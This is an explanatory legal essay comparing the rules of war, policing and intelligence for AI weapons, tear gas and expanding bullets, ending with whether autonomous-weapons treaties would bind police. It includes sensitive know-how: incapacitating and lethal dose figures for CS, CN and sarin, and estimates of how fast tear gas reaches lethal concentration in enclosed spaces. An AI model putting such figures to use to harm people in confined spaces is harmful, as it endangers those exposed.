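# Why AI uses forbidden abroad may still be permitted at home

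## The rules for war, policing and intelligence

Police in most countries may fire tear gas at a crowd, but soldiers may not fire it at an enemy, with some exceptions that the United States claims. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids riot control agents as a "method of warfare", but the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control" among the permitted purposes. Whether someone may use the gas therefore depends on the body of law they are acting under. The same is true of many uses of artificial intelligence, including software that recognises faces, scores people as risks or steers a weapon towards a target.

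The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers how parties fight a war. It applies only where an armed conflict exists, and governments and courts often disagree about whether one does. Law enforcement rules, which come from human rights law and national law, cover what police may do to people, and they also bind soldiers doing police work. Intelligence law covers how agencies gather information in secret, and nearly all of it is national.

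The rules for war, policing and intelligence can overlap. An army in an occupied town may fight insurgents under the rules for war in the morning and deal with a bread riot under the rules for policing in the afternoon. Human rights law also continues to apply during war. The UN Human Rights Committee is the group of experts that monitors the main civil rights treaty. Its *General comment No. 36* (2019) interprets the treaty as barring states from suspending the right to life, even in armed conflict.

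### War

The law of armed conflict assumes that the parties will kill each other's fighters and limits how they do it. Its central rule, distinction, allows a party to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. For people, this amounts to categorical targeting, which means an attacker may choose a person because he belongs to the enemy's forces, whatever he is doing, even if he is a soldier asleep in his barracks.

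Nobody may attack a fighter who is surrendering or who is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part can depend on motive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper on weapons that, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human action. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy loses protection while doing so, but one who steals them for money keeps it.

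Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the commander should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could foresee at the time, and it has no formula. The deaths of enemy fighters do not count as harm.

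The rules of war also require precautions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive. They must also warn civilians the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, taking military considerations into account, which leaves commanders a good deal of discretion.

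Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies before a weapon is used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* describes states as doing this in consultation with the ICRC, but the article puts the duty on the state alone, and no outside body checks the answer. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Reviewing AI is awkward because software changes. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning alters how it selects or engages targets, which could require many reviews.

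### Policing

Police start from the opposite premise, that nobody should get hurt. The standard statement is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which is not a treaty. The ICRC's *The Use of Weapons and Equipment in Law Enforcement Operations* (2020) observes that human rights bodies nonetheless use it to decide whether a killing was arbitrary.

The Principles require officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. If those fail, officers may use force, but only in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim, and they must keep injury to a minimum. They may use firearms against people only when milder means are insufficient, and only to meet an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents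 such a danger. Intentional killing is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers must identify themselves and give a warning before they fire, unless a warning would be dangerous or pointless. A public emergency does not excuse any departure from these rules.

These rules all require individualised necessity, meaning that force must be needed against a particular person at that moment because of the threat he or she poses. Gang membership alone is not enough. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that police may not use potentially lethal force to stop an escaping convict who poses no serious and imminent threat to others.

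Lawyers use the words necessity, proportionality and precaution in both war and policing, but the ICRC warns that their meanings differ. Proportionality in war does not count the target's own death as a harm, while in policing the harm to the suspect is usually the main consideration. A politician's promise that a system will be "proportionate" therefore tells the public little unless he specifies which test he means.

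International rules cover police weapons in less detail than police conduct. The ICRC rules out fully automatic fire and explosive weapons in policing, because officers cannot confine the effects to the person who poses the threat. But it found no international standards for assessing whether a particular police weapon is legal, and could only urge states to set up their own testing before purchase. A party to Additional Protocol I must review a new armed drone before its army adopts it, but no similar treaty clause requires a review before its police adopt one.

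The main safeguard on surveillance and searches is the warrant. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police who want to search a home or tap a phone must generally persuade a judge that they have probable cause and specify what they will search and seize. They don't need a warrant in emergencies, and traditionally they haven't needed one to watch what a person does in plain view on the street, though courts have begun to treat prolonged tracking differently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a phone's location records.

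### Intelligence

International law has few rules on peacetime spying, so the limits come mostly from each state's own statutes and courts. Spying also has a different aim from police work. An intelligence agency wants information, and the person it watches need not be suspected of a crime.

Most of these systems distinguish between foreigners abroad and people at home. In the United States, an agency that wants to wiretap someone inside the country for intelligence purposes ordinarily needs an order from a special court, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Congress wrote it in 2008, required no individual orders for foreigners outside the country. The court approved general procedures each year, and the agencies chose the targets. Much of the collection that takes place wholly abroad is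 authorized by a presidential order and involves no court. British law also confines bulk interception mainly to overseas communications, but it requires a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judge. Germany is a partial exception, because its Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the constitution's privacy protections also cover foreigners abroad.

States often hold themselves to looser rules for surveillance abroad than at home.

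Intelligence law has no separate standard for killing. When an agency uses force, either the law of armed conflict or human rights law applies. National law adds a procedure. In the United States, the president must sign a written finding before a covert action and report it to the intelligence committees of Congress, but the finding does not determine whether the action is legal under international law.

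The table compares the rules for war, policing and intelligence. "Targeting" means choosing whom to watch or attack. The entries on warrants and intelligence follow the American model, and other countries differ in detail.

| | Law of armed conflict | Law enforcement rules | Intelligence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Required: few limits; attackers must gather information to verify targets. Authorises: the commander. Reviews: the military itself, rarely a court. | Required: a legal basis, and for intrusive searches a warrant on individual suspicion. Authorises: a judge, except in emergencies. Reviews: trial courts and complaints bodies. | Required: for foreigners abroad, an intelligence purpose; for people at home, usually an individual order. Authorises: the agency or executive abroad, a special court at home. Reviews: inspectors, legislative committees, special courts. |
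| Targeting | Required: a combatant, a civilian taking direct part in hostilities, or a military objective. Authorises: the commander. Reviews: military investigators; criminal courts for suspected war crimes. | Required: suspicion of this person for arrest; an imminent threat from this person for lethal force. Authorises: a judge or the officer on the spot. Reviews: courts. | Required: a link to an intelligence need, not guilt. Authorises: the agency, within approved procedures. Reviews: as for surveillance. |
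| Force | Required: civilian harm that is not excessive, and all feasible precautions. Authorises: the commander, under rules of engagement. Reviews: as for targeting. | Required: milder means first; intentional killing only to protect life. Authorises: the officer, within law and standing rules. Reviews: mandatory report, independent authority, and a judicial process open to the family. | Required: no standard of its own; one of the other two sets applies. Authorises: in the US, the president by written finding. Reviews: legislative committees, usually in secret. |

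### One drone in four places

A small drone could recognise a person's face, follow that person and fire a single shot, either on an operator's command or on its own.

On a battlefield, using AI to recognise and follow a man raises few legal difficulties, and may help the commander verify the target. But a face match can at best establish who he is, not whether he is still a fighter or is trying to surrender. The attack can be lawful if an operator watches the video feed, assesses both points and considers who is standing nearby before firing.

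If the drone fires by itself, the commander has to make all those judgements in advance. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike that might follow will be lawful, wherever and whenever it comes. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which using such a weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoulder it. A drone sent after one named man is arguably a borderline case, since the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes systems that merely lock on to a target someone has already chosen. But the practical problem is the same, because the commander still does not know what the man will be doing, or who will be beside him, when the drone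 finds him.

**In a foreign intelligence operation**, such as a flight tracking an arms dealer through a neutral capital in peacetime, the agency's own law may require only an intelligence purpose. The host country will probably regard the flight as a crime and a breach of its sovereignty. If the dealer is a citizen of the agency's own country, stricter rules may apply to more intrusive collection. Because there is no armed conflict, the agency cannot lawfully shoot him merely for being an enemy of the state. Human rights law would allow it to fire only against an imminent threat to life. The United States has long disputed that the main civil rights treaty binds it outside its own territory, which weakens that protection in practice. Force inside another country also needs a justification under the UN Charter.

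Police can almost never lawfully use guns at a city protest. If a march has no permit but is peaceful, the United Nations principles require police to avoid force or, where that is impracticable, keep it to the minimum. If some marchers turn violent, officers may still shoot only at a person who meets the usual test of grave and imminent danger. The UN Human Rights Committee also tells states not to use less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, on crowds that they can manage by less harmful means.

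The law is less clear on whether police may film a demonstration from a drone. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights when Moscow police used face recognition to identify and arrest him. In 2021, a US federal appeals court held that Baltimore's police could not, without a warrant, run an aerial programme that tracked people's movements across the city. Neither ruling bans filming a demonstration, and using a drone to record a crowd for an hour without identifying anyone might well be lawful.

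**At a hostage siege**, where a gunman has begun to kill his captives, the shot may again be lawful, but for a different reason than on the battlefield. Police may kill him because nothing less will save the hostages. If he falls asleep, they must go in and arrest him, whereas a sleeping soldier may be shot in war. Police need no warrant to look through the window, and they may skip the warning if giving it would get someone killed. Facial recognition could help them avoid shooting a hostage. If the drone fired without a human decision, someone would have to explain how its software established that the shot was unavoidable at that moment. No treaty on policing mentions such a machine. Human Rights Watch assesses it under the existing right to life, which requires force to be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force to be a last resort.

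### Gaps, loopholes and three meanings of "forbidden"

A gap is any difference between two sets of rules for the same tool. The four settings above contain many gaps, most of them deliberate. A loophole is a gap that permits a use the ban's purpose would cover. Identifying a loophole therefore requires knowing why the ban exists as well as how it is worded.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, both because of the significant risk that they will violate the law of armed conflict and because it considers them ethically unacceptable. If states adopted the ban for war only, whether the omission of police was justified would depend on the main reason for the ban. Leaving police out of a ban based on legal risk would create a gap, but perhaps a sensible one, since a police cordon is easier to control than a front line. But if the objection is that no machine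 should choose which human being to kill, the omission is plainly a loophole, because a suspect's life is worth no less than a soldier's.

"Forbidden abroad" is just as slippery, and people use it for at least three different things.

An AI use may be forbidden by a specific ban, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. An AI system that delivers a banned chemical falls under the existing ban, but no treaty prohibits AI weapons as such. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the latest UN conference on the subject, in November 2026, ended with a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Where a specific ban exists, its scope clause, which defines when and to whom the ban applies, determines what the police may still do.

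An AI use can also be forbidden in war because it cannot meet a general rule. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, derives three conditions from the existing rules. Users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to a responsible human. A drone whose behaviour nobody can predict would therefore most likely be unlawful even without a new treaty. Some states and experts think the law of armed conflict allows any mix of humans and machines if the effects are lawful, while others think it requires human judgement in the attack itself. The general rules of war do not apply to policing at home, but this rarely makes the unpredictable drone permissible, because the ICRC says police should not use weapons whose effects they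 cannot strictly control.

Finally, it can mean a government's own policy. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. The directive constrains these weapons but does not ban them. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress or another country, and it does not apply to city police forces.

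## Tear gas and expanding bullets: banned in war, used by police

Police may use tear gas even though soldiers may not. Many police forces also fire bullets that flatten on impact, which a treaty bans in battle. Longuet (2017), in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, calls tear gas and these bullets the only two weapons that the rules treat this way. "Conduct of hostilities" means fighting an adversary in a war, as distinct from keeping order. If a ban that covers soldiers but not police can ever make sense, it should make sense for these two weapons.

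### How the bans arose

In the 1890s the British army's new rifle fired a narrow bullet in a hard metal jacket, which often went straight through a man without stopping him. In 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began cutting back the jacket at the tip so the soft lead core spread out when it hit flesh. The original bullet released about 20% of its energy inside the body, compared with about 80% for the "dum-dum". British troops used these bullets in colonial campaigns, causing large, jagged wounds.

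*Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) recounts that older bullets of plain soft lead also tended to expand. In 1874 Sweden proposed treating them like explosive bullets, which the major European powers had renounced at St Petersburg in 1868. The proposal failed because replacing the lead would have cost too much. Armies then adopted smokeless powder, which put more force on the bullet and so required a hard jacket. By 1899 most armies had already stopped using expanding bullets, so a ban had become affordable.

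Swiss and Dutch delegates proposed a ban on expanding bullets at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Twenty-two states voted for it, the United States and Britain voted against, and Portugal abstained. Under the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets*, the parties gave up bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", but only in a war between two or more of them. That limit left out colonial campaigns and also the police, whom the text never mentions. *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes that the ban has since become customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed, in both civil and international wars. The United States disagrees and regards an expanding bullet as unlawful only if its makers meant it to cause needless injury.

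The ban on tear gas came out of the First World War, in which armies released about 12,000 tonnes of irritant gases, roughly a tenth of all the gas they used. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". Most states took "other" to include tear gas. The equally authentic French text uses "similar" instead, which made the meaning of the ban disputable. Around 1970, Australia, Britain, Portugal and the United States contested the majority's reading.

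The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans riot control agents as a "method of warfare" (Article I(5), reproduced on the US State Department's treaty website) but allows them for law enforcement (Article II(9)(d)). It defines a riot control agent as a chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that fade soon after exposure ends.

Article II also limits that exception. In the text published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical falls outside the definition of a chemical weapon only as long as its "types and quantities" are consistent with a permitted purpose. The legal commentators Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp infer that nobody may load tear gas into artillery shells or bombs, whatever its stated purpose.

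### Does the tool do less harm at home?

When police in Ferguson, Missouri, fired tear gas at protesters in 2014, critics asked why officers could use on citizens what soldiers could not use on an enemy. American officials have asked, conversely, why soldiers should go without something that every police force has. Both complaints assume that a weapon is acceptable in both war and policing or in neither. Longuet argues instead that the same weapon does different harm in the two settings, and that even where the harm is equal, the wider consequences differ.

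The harm a gas does depends on the dose. Toxicologists calculate the dose in milligram-minutes per cubic metre by multiplying the concentration in the air by the time a person breathes it, so ten minutes in thin gas count the same as one minute in gas ten times as thick. For each chemical, they estimate the dose that incapacitates half the people exposed and the dose that kills half. CS and CN are the two main tear gases, and sarin is a nerve agent. The last column shows the lowest lethal estimate divided by the highest incapacitating one.

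| Chemical | Incapacitating dose | Lethal dose | Narrowest safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 0.1–10 | 25,000–60,000 | 2,500 times |
| CN | 20–40 | 8,500–11,000 | about 210 times |
| Sarin | 35 | 70 | 2 times |

A protester on an open street who can walk away from a cloud of CS is very unlikely to breathe in 2,500 times the dose that made him want to leave, but people in a tunnel may do so quickly. In Vietnam, American soldiers used CS to drive people out of underground shelters, usually without knowing how large the shelters were. Longuet relies on a 1977 book on the subject by Wil Verwey, who calculated how long it would take to reach the lowest lethal estimate of 25,000. One tear gas grenade would reach it in under two minutes in a shelter of 10 cubic metres, about the size of a small bathroom. A sprayer derived from farm equipment would take one minute in a tunnel of 200 cubic metres.

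The first figure is plausible. A dose of 25,000 in two minutes requires an average of 12,500 milligrams of CS per cubic metre of air, or 125 grams in the whole shelter. The estimates of the lethal dose are rough, but anyone who stayed in that shelter would reach even the highest, 60,000, in less than five minutes if the gas did not disperse. Alje Vennema, a doctor who worked in Vietnam, once treated between twenty and thirty people who had been exposed to heavy concentrations of CS, and half of them died with fluid in their lungs.

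American forces also put CS into artillery shells and into bombs that each released 36 kilograms. Near the point of impact, people could take in a lethal dose within a minute, even in the open air. So "tear gas" in Vietnam was quite different from what a police officer throws at a march, although the chemical was the same.

For bullets, the argument depends on kinetic energy. A common 9 mm police pistol round leaves the barrel with 490 joules, while the British dum-dum left its rifle with 3,136 joules, more than six times as much. Even with surgical care, about 12% of people shot in the abdomen by a 500-joule bullet die, compared with more than 50%, and perhaps close to 90%, for a 3,000-joule bullet. Robin Coupland, who studied the Red Cross's records of war surgery, found that the risk of death rises steeply over a narrow range of energy. Mortality stayed below 20% when the bullet transferred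 less than 1,100 joules to the body, but reached 60% at 1,400 joules and 80% at 1,500. A police pistol bullet cannot reach that range even if it transfers all its energy.

This is good evidence that police pistols do not inflict the wounds that the delegates of 1899 had in mind. But soldiers carry pistols too, and if a pistol's low energy makes expanding bullets acceptable for police, it should make them acceptable for soldiers. The US Defense Department reached much the same conclusion in 2015, when it opened a competition for a new service pistol that could fire expanding bullets.

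Longuet accepts that a ban based on effects would be better than one based on design, since some bullets that do not expand tumble inside the body and wound just as badly. Switzerland once proposed such a rule, which would have banned any bullet that, fired from 25 metres or more, transferred over 20 joules per centimetre during its first 15 centimetres in the body. States never adopted it, and Longuet insists that the 1899 ban on high-energy expanding bullets still stands.

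### Do the consequences differ?

Tear gas is banned in war mainly because of how an enemy might respond, and has little to do with how much it hurts. The Leiden Law Blog's *Is there any limitation on the use of tear gas* traces the ban to the fear that an enemy would retaliate with something deadlier. Soldiers who see a gas cloud approaching cannot wait for a laboratory to identify it, and a heavy dose of tear gas can produce symptoms similar to those of a light dose of nerve agent. After an attack in the Syrian city of Homs in December 2012, a leaked American diplomatic cable identified the chemical as BZ, a banned hallucinogen. The next day the US government said it had been a riot control agent. Troops under fire have little chance of identifying a gas when a government with time and laboratories could not do so at once.

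The side that starts with tear gas may also move on to lethal gas on its own initiative. Verwey called tear gas a "threshold weapon", because an army that has used one gas finds it easier to use the next. Armies used irritants before lethal agents in the Italian invasion of Ethiopia in 1935–36, the Japanese invasion of China in 1937, the Egyptian-led intervention in Yemen in the 1960s and the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. By some accounts the First World War followed this pattern too, since French troops used tear gas in August 1914, eight months before the German chlorine attack at Ypres.

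These cases suggest, but do not prove, that using tear gas in war leads to the use of lethal gas. An army that means to use mustard gas might well try irritants first, in which case the tear gas did not cause the escalation. And in Vietnam, American forces used CS for years without either side going on to use nerve or mustard gas. Still, a chemical war would be so destructive that even a modest risk of starting one is a decent reason for a ban. The risk is lower in policing, because rioters do not have sarin to retaliate with and police forces are not supposed to have the artillery and bombers that usually deliver lethal gas. Longuet knows of no case in which a state used chemicals designed to kill outside an armed conflict.

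For expanding bullets, which do not carry this risk, the difference lies in the rules on when someone may fire. Police like these bullets because they stop a dangerous person at once and are less likely to pass through him and hit a bystander. Both advantages would also help soldiers fighting in a crowded city. But a soldier may shoot an enemy who threatens nobody at that moment, while police may kill only when necessary to protect life. Longuet argues that this stricter condition makes up for the worse wounds the bullets cause. He adds that the law of war does not let an attacker protect civilians by inflicting worse wounds on enemy fighters, because it treats the protection of civilians and the ban on needless suffering as equally basic.

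### Police rifles and closed spaces

Police sometimes use rifles instead of pistols. On 26 March 2000, a Swiss police sniper fired an expanding bullet from a military rifle, killing a man who had barricaded himself in his flat after seriously wounding an officer. That is essentially the combination the delegates condemned in 1899, and the energy argument does not justify it. The justification then depends entirely on the rule about when police may shoot.

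It is reasonable to defend police use of expanding bullets on the grounds that they stop a person immediately. British soldiers wanted the dum-dum for the same reason, though, and most of the delegates at The Hague did not think it was good enough. In war, a soldier could fire the bullet at a sentry who poses no immediate threat, whereas a police marksman should fire only when someone must be stopped immediately, so the extra damage has a use.

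Some soldiers do police work. Longuet would let troops use expanding bullets in planned operations to rescue hostages, even from enemy fighters, if they follow the police rules on lethal force. He would not issue the bullets to ordinary soldiers who may have to switch between fighting and keeping order, because he doubts they could keep the two kinds of ammunition and the two sets of rules separate. Trobec sees an exception for "police like" military operations already emerging in some states' practice.

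Tear gas has a similar problem indoors. Police and guards have used it in closed spaces, especially to put down prison riots, and researchers have documented at least six deaths from CN in such places since the 1950s. In August 2013, Egyptian security forces fired tear gas into a van holding supporters of the Muslim Brotherhood, and thirty-seven of them suffocated. The dosage argument works against the police here, because a van is much like a Vietnamese bunker and the gas has the same effect in both. Longuet relies instead on the escalation argument. He is right that nobody was going to answer the gas in the van with nerve agent, but that does nothing to justify what happened to the people inside.

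He also worries about devices that could spread riot control agents in high concentrations, which about fifteen states and manufacturers were developing. If police acquire such devices, the difference between the doses used in policing and in war will shrink.

### From the police to the army

The police exception has repeatedly served as an argument for relaxing the ban in war. In March 1965, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defended the use of gas in Vietnam by saying that police everywhere used the same chemicals for riot control. This was inaccurate, because American forces also used adamsite, an older irritant that police had abandoned as too dangerous. Soldiers had instructions not to use it in operations "where deaths were not acceptable".

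Ten years later President Gerald Ford gave up part of this practice. Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, promised that American forces would not be the first to use riot control agents in a war, apart from "defensive military modes to save lives", and required the president's approval in advance for any use. He gave four examples of what remained permissible:

- controlling riots in areas under direct US military control, including riots by prisoners of war
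- situations where an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack and gas could reduce civilian casualties
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

Longuet accepts the first example as law enforcement, since an army that holds prisoners or occupies a town has to keep order there. The second is combat, because the gas is aimed at enemy forces, and so is most of the third. The fourth depends on who has stopped the convoy. Driving off an angry crowd is policing, but repelling an ambush by an organised armed group is combat. Ford introduced the examples with "such as", so the list is not complete.

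When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate made keeping the order a condition of ratification. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020) points out that the condition forbids the president to take any measure that would alter or eliminate the order. The treaty's requirements stay the same, since a state cannot excuse a breach of international law by citing its own legislation. But the order gives American commanders a standing basis in domestic law for uses that, on Longuet's reading, the treaty prohibits.

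In February 2003, a few weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told a congressional committee that he was trying to write rules that would let troops use riot control agents legally, according to the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Wants to Use Riot Control Agents in Combat*. Dawn's *Pentagon considering using riot control agents in Iraq* reported his complaint that troops could often shoot and kill someone but could not use a non-lethal gas on him. In April President George W. Bush authorised the gas in the circumstances Ford had listed. The timing was poor, because two months earlier his secretary of state had told the UN Security Council that Iraq had chemical weapons. The administration was therefore risking escalation by an enemy it believed had the weapons to escalate.

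Rumsfeld had a point that tear gas might save lives in an individual case, if the only alternative is to fire into a building where fighters are hiding among families. The ban accepts those deaths to keep gas off battlefields in general. But his argument assumes that gas will replace bullets. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, warn that forces may combine incapacitating chemicals with firearms and so kill more people.

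The Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* also cites police practice on bullets. It uses law enforcement agencies' wide use of expanding bullets to support the view that states do not consider them inherently inhumane. If Longuet is right about the energy figures, this proves little about rifles, because police acceptance of a 490-joule bullet does not imply acceptance of a 3,000-joule one.

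### The Moscow theatre siege

But states have also narrowed what police may do. In October 2002, armed Chechen separatists held about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces filled the building with a secret chemical, probably derived from the anaesthetic fentanyl, then stormed it and shot all the hostage-takers. The chemical killed more than 120 hostages, or over one in eight.

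The chemical was an incapacitant, not tear gas. As a rule of thumb, according to the Arms Control Association, riot control agents irritate people so that they leave, while incapacitants make them unable to run away. That alone makes the dose harder to control, because an unconscious person keeps breathing the chemical until someone carries him out. The British Medical Association concluded in 2007 that no existing drug could incapacitate people in such a situation without a risk of death, and that none was likely in the foreseeable future.

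In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life in two respects but not in a third. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the judges accepted the decision to use the gas but faulted the planning of the rescue. The other violation was procedural, which means it concerned the state's duty to investigate deaths. Russia had to pay about 1.25 million euros.

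The Strasbourg court had judged a single desperate decision, in which a government might reasonably take a terrible risk. Ten years later, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention considered the broader question of whether police should have the weapon at all. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records their decision that spraying such chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". They relied on advice from the organisation's scientists that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the police need it to work fast.

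The vote was 85 to 10. In a joint statement, China, Iran, Russia and Syria rejected the decision, saying it exceeded the organisation's powers and had no legal effect. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. TASS quoted him as saying there were about 10,000 such substances, many with ordinary uses in farming and medicine.

Crowley and Dando support the decision but agree that it lacks a definition. They also note that it covers aerosols, so police could argue that it leaves out darts or a true gas, and that it doesn't address chemicals that affect other parts of the body. They add that the members tied the decision to the current state of science and asked for regular reviews, so they might reconsider it if a safer drug appeared. The ICRC's *Toxic chemicals as weapons for law enforcement* calls for a simpler rule that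 would let police use riot control agents but no other toxic chemicals. The ICRC fears a "slippery slope" in which chemicals developed for the police end up in war, particularly where policing and fighting happen side by side.

### Two questions for any gap

This history raises two questions about any tool that the rules treat differently in war and in policing. Does it do less harm at home, and do the wider consequences of using it differ there?

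The first test is whether a tool is acceptable as police actually use it. Tear gas is acceptable on an open street but not in a locked van, and expanding bullets are acceptable in a pistol but not in a rifle. The Moscow chemical failed this test badly. The 2021 decision rests mainly on that failure, although its drafters also mentioned the danger that chemical weapons might re-emerge.

Longuet treats his two arguments as nearly independent, so a good answer to the second question could justify a tool that fails the first. This is sometimes true. A police sniper's bullet is as destructive as a soldier's, but the stricter rule on when police may shoot protects the person who might be hit. Using gas on the men in the Egyptian van carried no risk of escalation, which removed one reason for banning the gas but did not protect the men from it. A difference in consequences can therefore excuse equal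 harm only if it protects the people who would suffer that harm.

For AI the first question will be harder to answer, because a program that selects targets has no lethal dose. The nearest equivalent is probably its error rate. Like a dose, an error rate depends on where people use the program, so a rate measured on a battlefield may not predict the rate on a city street.

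## The view that bans written for war leave police use open

States have not yet banned any type of autonomous weapon, so they can still decide whether a ban will bind their police. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty that would apply "under any circumstances", including peacetime policing. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 groups that Human Rights Watch helped to found, wants the same. So did the late Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. They worry that a treaty will leave the police out, mainly because of where states are discussing it.

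### How the police could drop out

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which deals with policing as well as war, Heyns warned that governments might turn lethal robots on domestic opponents and demonstrators. He noted that armed drones had already spread beyond recognised battlefields. He asked every state to stop testing, producing, transferring and using such machines until there were international rules, and he did not limit the request to war. In a 2014 report to the General Assembly, he sought a single approach to war and policing that would cover less-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones.

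In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and most of the talks since 2014 have taken place under that treaty. Human Rights Watch thinks this is why delegates have mostly asked whether the weapons could comply with the law of armed conflict.

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, five so far. It originally applied mainly to wars between states. For states that accept it, a 2001 amendment extends the CCW to civil wars but expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A protocol on autonomous weapons would apply in the same situations unless its drafters chose otherwise. It would bar an army from sending a banned drone against enemy infantry, but would not stop the same country's police from flying it over a riot, its border guards along a fence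 or its prison officers above an exercise yard.

A rule against using a weapon in war also does not stop anyone from making it, so a company could develop the targeting software, sell it to police and border forces, and keep its production line running. If a war then broke out, the army could get the weapon within weeks. Other governments would struggle to tell police stocks from military ones, because the hardware and most of the software would be identical.

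Companies have tried to sell armed drones for use at home. In 2014 Desert Wolf, a South African firm, was marketing a drone that shoots pepper balls at crowds, and it told the BBC that a mining company had ordered 25. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser drone to stop school shootings, then paused the project after most of its ethics board resigned. A human operator was to control each drone, so neither was an autonomous weapon. These cases show that some buyers outside the armed forces want drones that can hurt people, but they are not evidence that anyone wants drones that choose their own targets.

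Another difficulty is that the title of the CCW expert group's talks refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons, while police would probably start with machines armed with Tasers, pepper balls or tear gas. A protocol that applied to policing but kept the word "lethal" might still leave out the machines that police are most likely to buy. The rules on less-lethal weapons that Heyns requested would have covered them.

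### Would leaving out the police be a loophole?

As with tear gas, whether the case for banning autonomous weapons in war extends to police use depends on the reason for the ban. Human Rights Watch says these weapons would infringe six human rights obligations and principles, including the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. On dignity, it argues that a machine that identifies people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points, and that it kills without understanding what a life is worth. That objection applies equally whether the machine is used against strikers or soldiers.

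Human Rights Watch also sees dangers specific to policing. A machine would have difficulty telling peaceful protesters from violent ones, and people might stay home because they feared it. Someone facing a robot may not know how to behave, and the software could mistake fear for a threat. After a wrongful killing, prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator who could not have understood or predicted what the machine did.

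Some of these arguments depend on the state of the technology. Human Rights Watch considers it unlikely that software will ever read human behaviour as well as a person does. Forecasts of what AI will never do have often been wrong, and a treaty based on this one might look outdated before it entered into force. Human officers also misread frightened suspects. The organisation accepts that soldiers and police violate people's rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that people can also respect those rights and face the consequences when they don't. Its dignity objection would still apply even if the software never made a mistake.

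Governments that worry only about errors in battle could still reasonably ban the weapons there and test them separately for police use, though no treaty would require the tests.

### What a treaty forbids, and when

A treaty's list of forbidden acts can matter as much for the police as its scope clause.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the clearest example of a ban that also covers police. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, apart from a few kept to train people to clear them. A prison service in a member country may not lay mines along a prison fence, and no factory in that country may make mines for it.

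The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same opening words and a similar list, yet police may still use tear gas. Its definition of a chemical weapon contains an exception for law enforcement, so the broad ban does not cover that use. An AI treaty could likewise ban autonomous weapons "under any circumstances" but define them as systems designed for military operations, which would exempt the police.

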